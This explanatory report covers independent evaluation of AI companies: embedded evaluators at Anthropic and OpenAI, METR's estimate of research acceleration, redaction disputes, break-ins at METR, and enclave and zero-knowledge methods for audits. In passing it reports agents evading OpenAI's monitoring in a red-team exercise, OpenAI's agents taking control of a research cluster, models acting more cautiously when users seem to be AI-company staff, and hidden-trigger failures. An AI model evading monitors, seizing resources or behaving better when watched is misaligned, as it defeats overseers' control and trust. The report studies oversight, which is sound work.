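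### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them.

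Anthropic can still require redactions. Amodei had said these might cover security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but that the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with several companies, each company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Under both arrangements, the company makes the final decision on disclosing non-public facts.

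Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. The table draws on the assessors' own announcements and on the passages of OpenAI's post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A checkpoint is a version of a model that the developer saves during training.

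| Assessor | Subject | What it can read | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected training data, test results, records of changes to training, and behaviour that monitors flagged | Its own tests on selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records | Its own experiments on checkpoints from that run |
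| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Selected tests, many transcripts, models' raw reasoning and safety documents | Some of its own tests on a handful of models, at least one of them internal |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Models' internal workings | Its own software for analysing them |

OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope in advance. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December.

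Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in the most detail. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks.

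OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Transluce has also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because most of the agents in the Hugging Face case were copies of an unreleased model. But Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

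A different rule covers what Apollo Research learns in conversation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless it confirms it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records, or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from employees' mistaken remarks, but it also lets the company keep accurate information out of the report when no other evidence exists.

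Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role is much like a contractor's. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Critics said these arrangements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

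### The conditions evaluators asked for

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had set out what they wanted in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They asked for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent and control their own reports. No AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
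2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to reach the company's board directly, and any redactions should follow a time-limited process and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
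4. Companies should not be able to retaliate, for example by suing, and evaluators' funding should survive an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff, except where customers' or other outsiders' data needs protection.

Some signatories work for organisations, including METR and Transluce, that would supply the evaluators, so they have an interest in the outcome. Many others are academics, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

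OpenAI's pilots meet some of these conditions. The company has admitted several organisations, and Transluce can take a dispute to the board committee, but the pilots clearly fail the fifth condition. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to meeting it, but the letter also accepts redaction to protect intellectual property, and that exception turned out to matter more than any other term.

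### What companies have to lose

Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes two unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

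The fear of leaks between companies is reasonable because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator who knows which training methods worked at one could help the other, even by accident. Banning evaluators from working at both would reduce this risk, but it would also use up the small supply of experts faster and make it harder to compare companies.

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It presents evaluators as a solution, since they can see the evidence and give the public reasoned conclusions. Another argument for secrecy is that, if AI research is already moving dangerously fast, a public account of how one company sped it up would help the others do the same.

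But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, the size of an efficiency gain from a new training method is valuable to a competitor and is direct evidence of how fast models are improving. At present, the company decides which consideration prevails. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

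### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, shows what such a decision can cost. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of that period came before the October announcement. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

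Anthropic gave METR measurements from its main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". METR also saw data on staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Nearly all of this was data access. An evaluator cannot learn how fast a company's research is going by questioning one finished model.

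METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how benchmark scores relate to broader real-world ability.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

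| Evidence | Current rate of progress (earlier rate = 1) |
|---|---|
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores of all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These ratios depend heavily on the earlier rate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, so progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier rate was really 13.6 points, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, but also that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

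METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8 and other changes added the rest. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

### Why a factor of two mattered

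Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of Anthropic's risk report was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested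 that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The review may not have caused the change, since Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

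This episode is the best evidence that deep access can improve accountability. People outside the company could compare the public report with the private one only because Anthropic had shared both.

### What readers lost to the redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say when Anthropic did so and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

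The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms have improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed these gaps in a table, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but cannot tell whether it would persuade them. The public index scores are consistent with figures both above and below two, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement about whether Anthropic had already doubled its pace. METR concedes that they have to do so more than is ideal.

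Readers also cannot interpret the redacted evidence for themselves. METR writes that much of it had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the project endorsed the headline estimate, which implies that some did not. In ordinary science, other experts could examine the same data and debate what it shows, but here they have only the weaker part of it.

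According to Mowshowitz, one of the report's central conclusions is that METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, which is a particular loss because the conclusion affects how urgently a government should act. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Lawmakers could then examine the evidence without giving it to competitors, if they kept it confidential.

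### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem of ensuring that access to a company's operations produces useful results. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none. He said auditors mainly need people who can tell them what the documents mean. If Chiodo is right, OpenAI's limits on conversations with staff may do more harm than its limits on files. When METR's access was announced, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

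Working inside a company could distort some tests. Transluce reported in August that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator who tests a model from a company account may appear to be an employee, and so see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Evaluators could check for this by running the same tests under several identities.

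### Does deeper access make companies more accountable?

There is a good case that meaningful external testing requires evaluators who work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an outsider with access only to the model cannot inspect them.

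Results at OpenAI support the argument. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when testing began. OpenAI says it has since started monitoring every such run for its most capable models.

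In that case the company agreed with the finding and acted on it. Access is a weaker check when the company disagrees, because the evaluators depend on its consent. During METR's assessment at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion. That division would have been useful evidence about a company that says it wants to slow down. METR could report that Anthropic had dropped the check, but could not carry it out. As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by being critical.

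Money is a smaller worry, at least for METR. In August METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, so it could survive losing any one company's goodwill, though it could not do this kind of work without it. Personal ties are harder to manage. One member of the METR team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Edwards calls seating auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR's criticism of the August report suggests that capture had not gone far at Anthropic, but the team had been there for less than three months.

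Very few outsiders get this access. Six METR employees at Anthropic and six from Apollo Research at OpenAI provide much of the outside scrutiny at the two companies, and METR is one of the evaluators at both. If METR has a blind spot, it may miss the same problem at each company. Admitting a second team to examine the same unredacted evidence would help more than giving the first team more files, because readers could then see whether the two teams agreed. The Forum's second condition broadly supports this, but OpenAI has given its four assessors different subjects, so they will seldom check each other's work.

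### The White House deadlines

Government pressure has so far come through voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, AI companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

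The deadline could get companies that have been slower to admit outsiders to let them in. It may change little at OpenAI, which has already presented its November pilots as fulfilling the Accord. The companies also have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may determine what auditors can see before anyone has decided what they should check.

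## Break-ins at an evaluator and ways to test without handing over data

AI companies limit outside access partly because they fear that evaluators will leak what they learn. Attackers can also steal this information from evaluators. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen one of its access keys in March and that hackers had probed its systems in May. After investigating with security consultants, METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considers both incidents near-misses.

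### The two incidents at METR

METR sorts the company data it handles into four classes, from least to most sensitive:

1. Published data, such as transcripts and results that anyone can read.
2. Unpublished results and outputs from public models, and the keys for using those models.
3. Outputs from private models, reasoning that companies hide from users, and keys to private models or to models without their usual safeguards.
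4. Confidential business information, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

Information barriers restrict who can reach the third and fourth classes, while researchers can work more freely with the rest.

In March, a researcher with no access to the two sensitive classes was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in its AI-written software silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, took a key to METR's account for public models, and used about $600,000 of model credits over three weeks.

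The theft went unnoticed partly because the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to show the extra usage. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were used to heavy usage and stray error messages, because large evaluations produce both.

In May, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to leading models. The hackers were using AI agents to look for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer, and a bug made unpublished results accessible. The database should have contained only data from the first two classes, but someone had included some outputs from sensitive models by mistake.

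METR took the service down after the warning, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any non-public data.

METR's conclusion about the March theft is well supported, because the key worked only for public models and METR's security consultant, Calif, made its own assessment. The May incident is more worrying because sensitive outputs were accessible and METR learned this from a stranger. METR's four data classes could not protect data that someone had put in the wrong class.

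METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, tightened its rules on keeping keys and data on outside machines, and added spending alerts where possible. Researchers must now get a security review before putting an application online. METR has also hired a security lead and shut down systems it no longer needed. These changes address the causes of both incidents. However, METR is unusually well funded, and a small university team might struggle to do the same.

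### What each kind of access puts at risk

The damage from a break-in depends on what the evaluator holds.

| What the evaluator has | What a thief or dishonest evaluator could gain |
|---|---|
| Records and documents | People's private information, training methods, weaknesses in safeguards |
| Black-box access | Memorised training data, or enough answers to train an imitation of the model |
| Word probabilities | Clues to the model's size and design |
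| A version without safeguards | Help with a cyberattack or other harmful task |
| Weights | The model itself |

Records and weights are the most dangerous things to hand over, because a company can cancel a stolen key but can't recall a copied file. Black-box access to a public model adds little risk, because any customer could collect its answers or try to extract its training data, as experts in the New York Times case did. The risk is greater with an unreleased model, which competitors cannot yet study.

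*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* considers leaks by evaluators unlikely and suggests ways to reduce the risk. One is to let evaluators examine a model's internals through a controlled interface and run some white-box tests without receiving the weights. The company would still have to secure the interface, but someone who broke into the evaluator's office would not find a copy of the model.

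Evaluators also have data to protect. If they test a model through a company's ordinary interface, the company receives every question. It may promise not to keep the questions, but evaluators usually cannot check. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it tested. Evaluators may also have questions about weapons or cyberattacks that they do not want to share with anyone.

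Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy". There is a good case that both need protection when an evaluator wants to run a secret test on a secret model. The evaluator may use only questions it is willing to reveal if its test isn't protected, and the developer may refuse deeper access if its model isn't. But many useful audits don't need a secret test. Obermeyer and colleagues could have told the maker of the hospital score exactly what they planned to calculate, because telling them would not have changed the patients' illnesses.

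### Working on the company's premises

The simplest way to avoid handing over data is for evaluators to work where it is already stored. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". METR has since begun working in Anthropic's offices, so the obstacles were not permanent.

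A company using this approach might take the following steps:

1. It checks the evaluators' backgrounds and has them sign a confidentiality agreement.
2. It gives them temporary accounts that open only the systems they need.
3. It logs which files they open and what they do with them.
4. It keeps the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room.
5. It reviews what they want to take away or publish.

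Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, under a stricter agreement. An AI system could analyse material that is too sensitive even for that and give the auditors a summary. Fewer people would know the secret, but the auditors would depend on the AI system's accuracy, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

When evaluators work on site, the company still has to trust them, because it can stop them from copying a file but not from remembering what they read. The evaluators have to trust the company's computers and the records on them. They may also have to reveal their tests, since a company that controls the machine can usually see what runs on it. On-site work would have kept the sensitive outputs out of METR's database, although a company's own systems can be vulnerable too. In July, OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's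 research clusters.

Much of the cost is staff time. *Expanding External Access* warns that companies may have few people experienced in running such safeguards, and that those people may be busy. It recommends appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and following common standards, so the two sides don't have to negotiate every term from scratch.

On-site access does not show that the records are complete, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found at OpenAI. Outsiders also cannot repeat the work. In *METR DFIR Role*, the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer (2026) complained that policymakers in that case "received a claim and no artifact to replay".

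### How a secure enclave keeps both sides' secrets

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs a computation without showing its contents to the machine's owner. An evaluator can put a secret test inside, a developer can put in a secret model, and neither has to see what the other supplied. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One side rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
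2. The enclave calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software it is running. It signs the hash with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects from the agreed software. This check is known as attestation.
4. The developer sends in the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator sends in the test and the code that scores the answers. Both use encrypted connections.
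5. Each side reviews the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
6. If both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys at the end. Someone at the cloud company who inspected the memory would see only scrambled data.

Step 5 creates a difficulty because the code may contain trade secrets. A developer might not want an evaluator to see how its model is built, but the evaluator needs to know that the code won't copy the test questions and send them out. The proposed solution lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could include a function that adds two sets of numbers, but not one that opens an internet connection.

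The evaluator and developer do not have to trust each other completely, but they have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company not to conspire against them. They also depend on the software and hardware having no serious flaws. Researchers have extracted information from earlier generations of secure chips, for example by measuring how long a computation takes.

### From a five-row trial to a Google model

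OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a deliberately small test. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions.

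The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent most of the rest preparing and approving the computation. The time would not grow in proportion to the number of questions, because people can approve one program whether it runs five or 5,000. But a real evaluation would have more complicated code to review, and lawyers might want to review the agreement.

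The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure. It did not test whether they would trust it with anything valuable, because both the model and the data were public, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges. The evaluator could also see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide.

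In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with real secrets. It put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, into an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, supplied unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks. The questions, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff encrypted the questions, then decrypted and assessed the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore.

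This was a considerable advance on the 2024 trial because both sides had something to lose. But the paper doesn't report the number of questions or the model's scores, so it is evidence that the method can run, but not that it finds problems other methods miss.

The protection for the evaluators was also weaker than the announcement implied. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper describes three gaps:

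- The model used some of Google's private code, which the evaluators could not inspect or restrict to the approved list.
- Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but could not rebuild it exactly and check that they got the same hash.
- Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

Google, the developer from which the evaluators wanted to hide their questions, also owned the cloud. Enclaves are meant to protect users from the cloud company, assuming it does not collude with the chip manufacturer. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, and AVERI knew about the private code and accepted the arrangement. But the pilot relied on trust in Google, as an ordinary contract would. Using another company's cloud and an independent attestation service would be a stronger test, though the evaluators would still need some way to check the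 private code.

### The cost of an enclave and what it leaves out

Trask and colleagues put an enclave's computing overhead at under 5%, though this figure comes from a 2023 article by the chip maker NVIDIA, not from a measurement in the pilot. They regard legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles. Development has also been expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation* lists a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves and evaluations of leading models. The US standards agency NIST plans to use OpenMined's software in its research on AI evaluation.

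The pilot used one NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models would need many more chips. If each weight takes two bytes, a model with a trillion weights needs 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill at least 25 H100s. The chips would have to exchange data constantly over encrypted connections. The 2024 report warned that the timing of these exchanges could reveal something about the model's design, so a method that is secure on one chip might not be secure on 25.

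A test in an enclave cannot show that the developer supplied the same model its customers use. Attestation can confirm which software ran, but the developer could load weights that behave better than those in the product. To rule this out, an evaluator would need evidence that links the two sets of weights, such as matching hashes. The test also would not reveal how the developer trained the model or whether its staff ignored warnings.

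The procedure suits a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt kept changing their questions as they learned more about OpenAI's agents. In an enclave, each new analysis might need separate approval. The evaluator and developer could approve a more flexible program at the start, but the developer would then have less control over what information left the enclave.

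Results can reveal secrets even if the enclave works perfectly. If an evaluator asked for the average illness score of a group with only one patient, the answer would be that patient's score. Differential privacy would add noise to such answers, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that OpenMined's tools can combine it with enclaves.

Enclaves can also help when the evaluator wants to use real records. MLCommons runs MedPerf, a platform that lets researchers test medical AI on patient data without the data leaving the hospital. It has also evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in an enclave on Google's cloud. A similar setup could let a hospital check a vendor's risk score against its own patients' illnesses without showing the vendor their records.

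### Proving a calculation without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. A company could prove, for example, that a certain photograph was not in its training data without letting anyone see the other photographs. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, developed an early method for such audits:

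1. The developer publishes a "commitment" to its training data and another to its model's weights. A commitment is a short code that hides the material but prevents the developer from swapping it for something else later.
2. The developer publishes a proof that training on the committed data produced the committed weights.
3. An auditor asks a question that a program can answer, such as whether a copyrighted image is in the data.
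4. The developer runs the program privately and publishes the answer with a proof that it used the committed material.

The auditor has to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not a cloud company or chip manufacturer. The method hides the data and weights but reveals the model's architecture. The researchers tested it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than today's leading language models.

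The main drawback is that producing a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported a method that could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If each question took the full 15 minutes, proving the runs for a 1,000-question test would take 250 hours, or more than ten days, on one machine. Long answers would take longer, since a language model runs again for each new word or word fragment. Proving how a company trained a model of that size would be much harder than proving one run.

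Zero-knowledge proofs also reveal the auditor's questions to the developer, which needs them to run the calculation. This makes the proofs a poor fit for secret benchmarks, but they could work well for questions the auditor is willing to publish, such as whether a dataset contains a particular book.

A proof also cannot show that the developer committed to all the relevant data. Suppose a hiring tool recommended 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. Before committing to its records, the developer deletes 150 of the Black applicants whom the tool rejected. The recommendation rate for Black applicants rises from 45% to 53% (450 of 850), and the impact ratio rises to 0.88. The developer could then publish a valid proof that it had calculated 0.88 correctly.

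Training data are somewhat harder to falsify in this way. If a developer leaves out books it used in training, the remaining data will not normally produce the same weights, so the proof in step 2 will fail. This protection works only if the auditor can confirm that the committed weights belong to the model in use. It could also fail if the developer started from an older model and the proof did not cover how that model was trained.

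Logs and outcome data have no such link to the model. One remedy would be to make companies commit to each record when they create it, so that they could not delete it unnoticed before an audit. Auditors could also compare the records with a separate source, as Wijk and colleagues did with the agents' message board. Neither method would recover events that nobody recorded.

Researchers are exploring other ways to check companies' claims. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a May 2026 event where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed several of them. These included physical sensors and recomputation, in which a checker repeats some of a company's calculations and compares the results. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, with the highest for audits that can rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged the top two levels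 not yet feasible.

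## Does data access or testing access matter more?

A company may give evaluators records, let them run its system, or do both. Researchers disagree about which to ask for first. Cen and Alur make the main case for testing. Casper and colleagues argue that tests of a system's outputs miss too much, and that evaluators also need its internals, documents and data.

### Why Cen and Alur put testing first

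Cen and Alur consider four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the weights) and the finished model. An auditor who has only one of the first three can't tell how the finished model behaves, because each is compatible with many different models.

Around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times as much weight as a "like". Facebook did not detect the problem with this until 2019, when its own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it. An auditor who could only send queries would have struggled to discover the weighting.

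They nevertheless treat black-box access as the minimum, for four practical reasons:

- It reveals less about the company's technology than the alternatives.
- Auditors can use it before release, and can try situations that have not yet arisen.
- The same test works on different models, and still works after a developer redesigns one.
- AI systems are easy to test repeatedly. To test a firm's human recruiters in the same way, an auditor would have to gather them all and give them applications to assess, and they could hide their real preferences.

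Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This claim is the weakest part of their argument, and they leave the problem of manipulated audits to future work.

They also concede that black-box tests do not show whether developers followed good practice or what they intended, which American law often considers when deciding who is to blame. The tests may do little to help someone find out why a model rejected them, or to help a developer fix a fault.

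How much access an auditor gets also depends on what the auditor presumes at the start. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, but the employer hands over records for only 20 of each. Chance alone often produces a gap of 15 points in samples that small. An auditor who presumes the tool complies with the law until shown otherwise would have to pass it, so the employer gains by sharing little. If the auditor instead presumes the tool does not comply, the employer has a reason to share more. Cen and Alur point out that New York's law on hiring tools requires "statistically significant" audits without settling which presumption applies.

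Cen and Alur's objection to data access is convincing, but it concerns training data. Logs of a system's decisions come from the finished model, so they do not have the same weakness. They even count observing the scores a hiring tool gives applicants as a form of black-box access. Outcome data, which revealed the bias in the COMPAS and hospital scores, records what later happened to people, and querying a system cannot reveal this. Cen and Alur's argument is therefore a reason to prefer testing to training data as evidence of how a system behaves, but not to prefer testing to records of the system's use.

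### What black-box tests miss

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Evaluators have to guess which ones are relevant, and they can easily miss a rare failure. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular six-digit number, an evaluator who tried 10,000 different six-digit numbers would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

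An evaluator with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently. For an image model, the evaluator can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the chance of a failure, make the most promising changes, and repeat. Language models are harder to attack this way because there is nothing halfway between two words, but researchers have found workable approximations. Evaluators can also train the model further on a few harmful examples, which can undo its safety training and reveal abilities that are normally hidden.

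White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the evaluator can try many conversations and fail to find an example, whereas white-box access lets them check whether the model's activations differ between the two kinds of user. If nothing in the activations distinguishes a conservative from a liberal, the model is unlikely to be favouring either. The check is less useful if the activations do differ, because a model can represent a user's politics without adjusting its answers to suit them.

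Documents and data help evaluators decide where to look. If a developer relied on an unrepresentative group of people to rate a model's answers, an evaluator could test the model for that group's biases. The developer's test results would show what it had already tested. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child sexual abuse that others had overlooked. Documents and data also help answer the question of responsibility, which Cen and Alur concede black-box tests cannot answer.

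White-box access makes more methods possible, but those methods do not always beat a good black-box test. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running white-box searches on models that anyone could download, then reusing the attacks on the closed models. The white-box methods were valuable, but the researchers did not need the weights of GPT-4 or Claude 2. In the AuditBench experiments, AI agents found more hidden behaviours by generating varied conversations than by using any of the tools for examining a model's internals.

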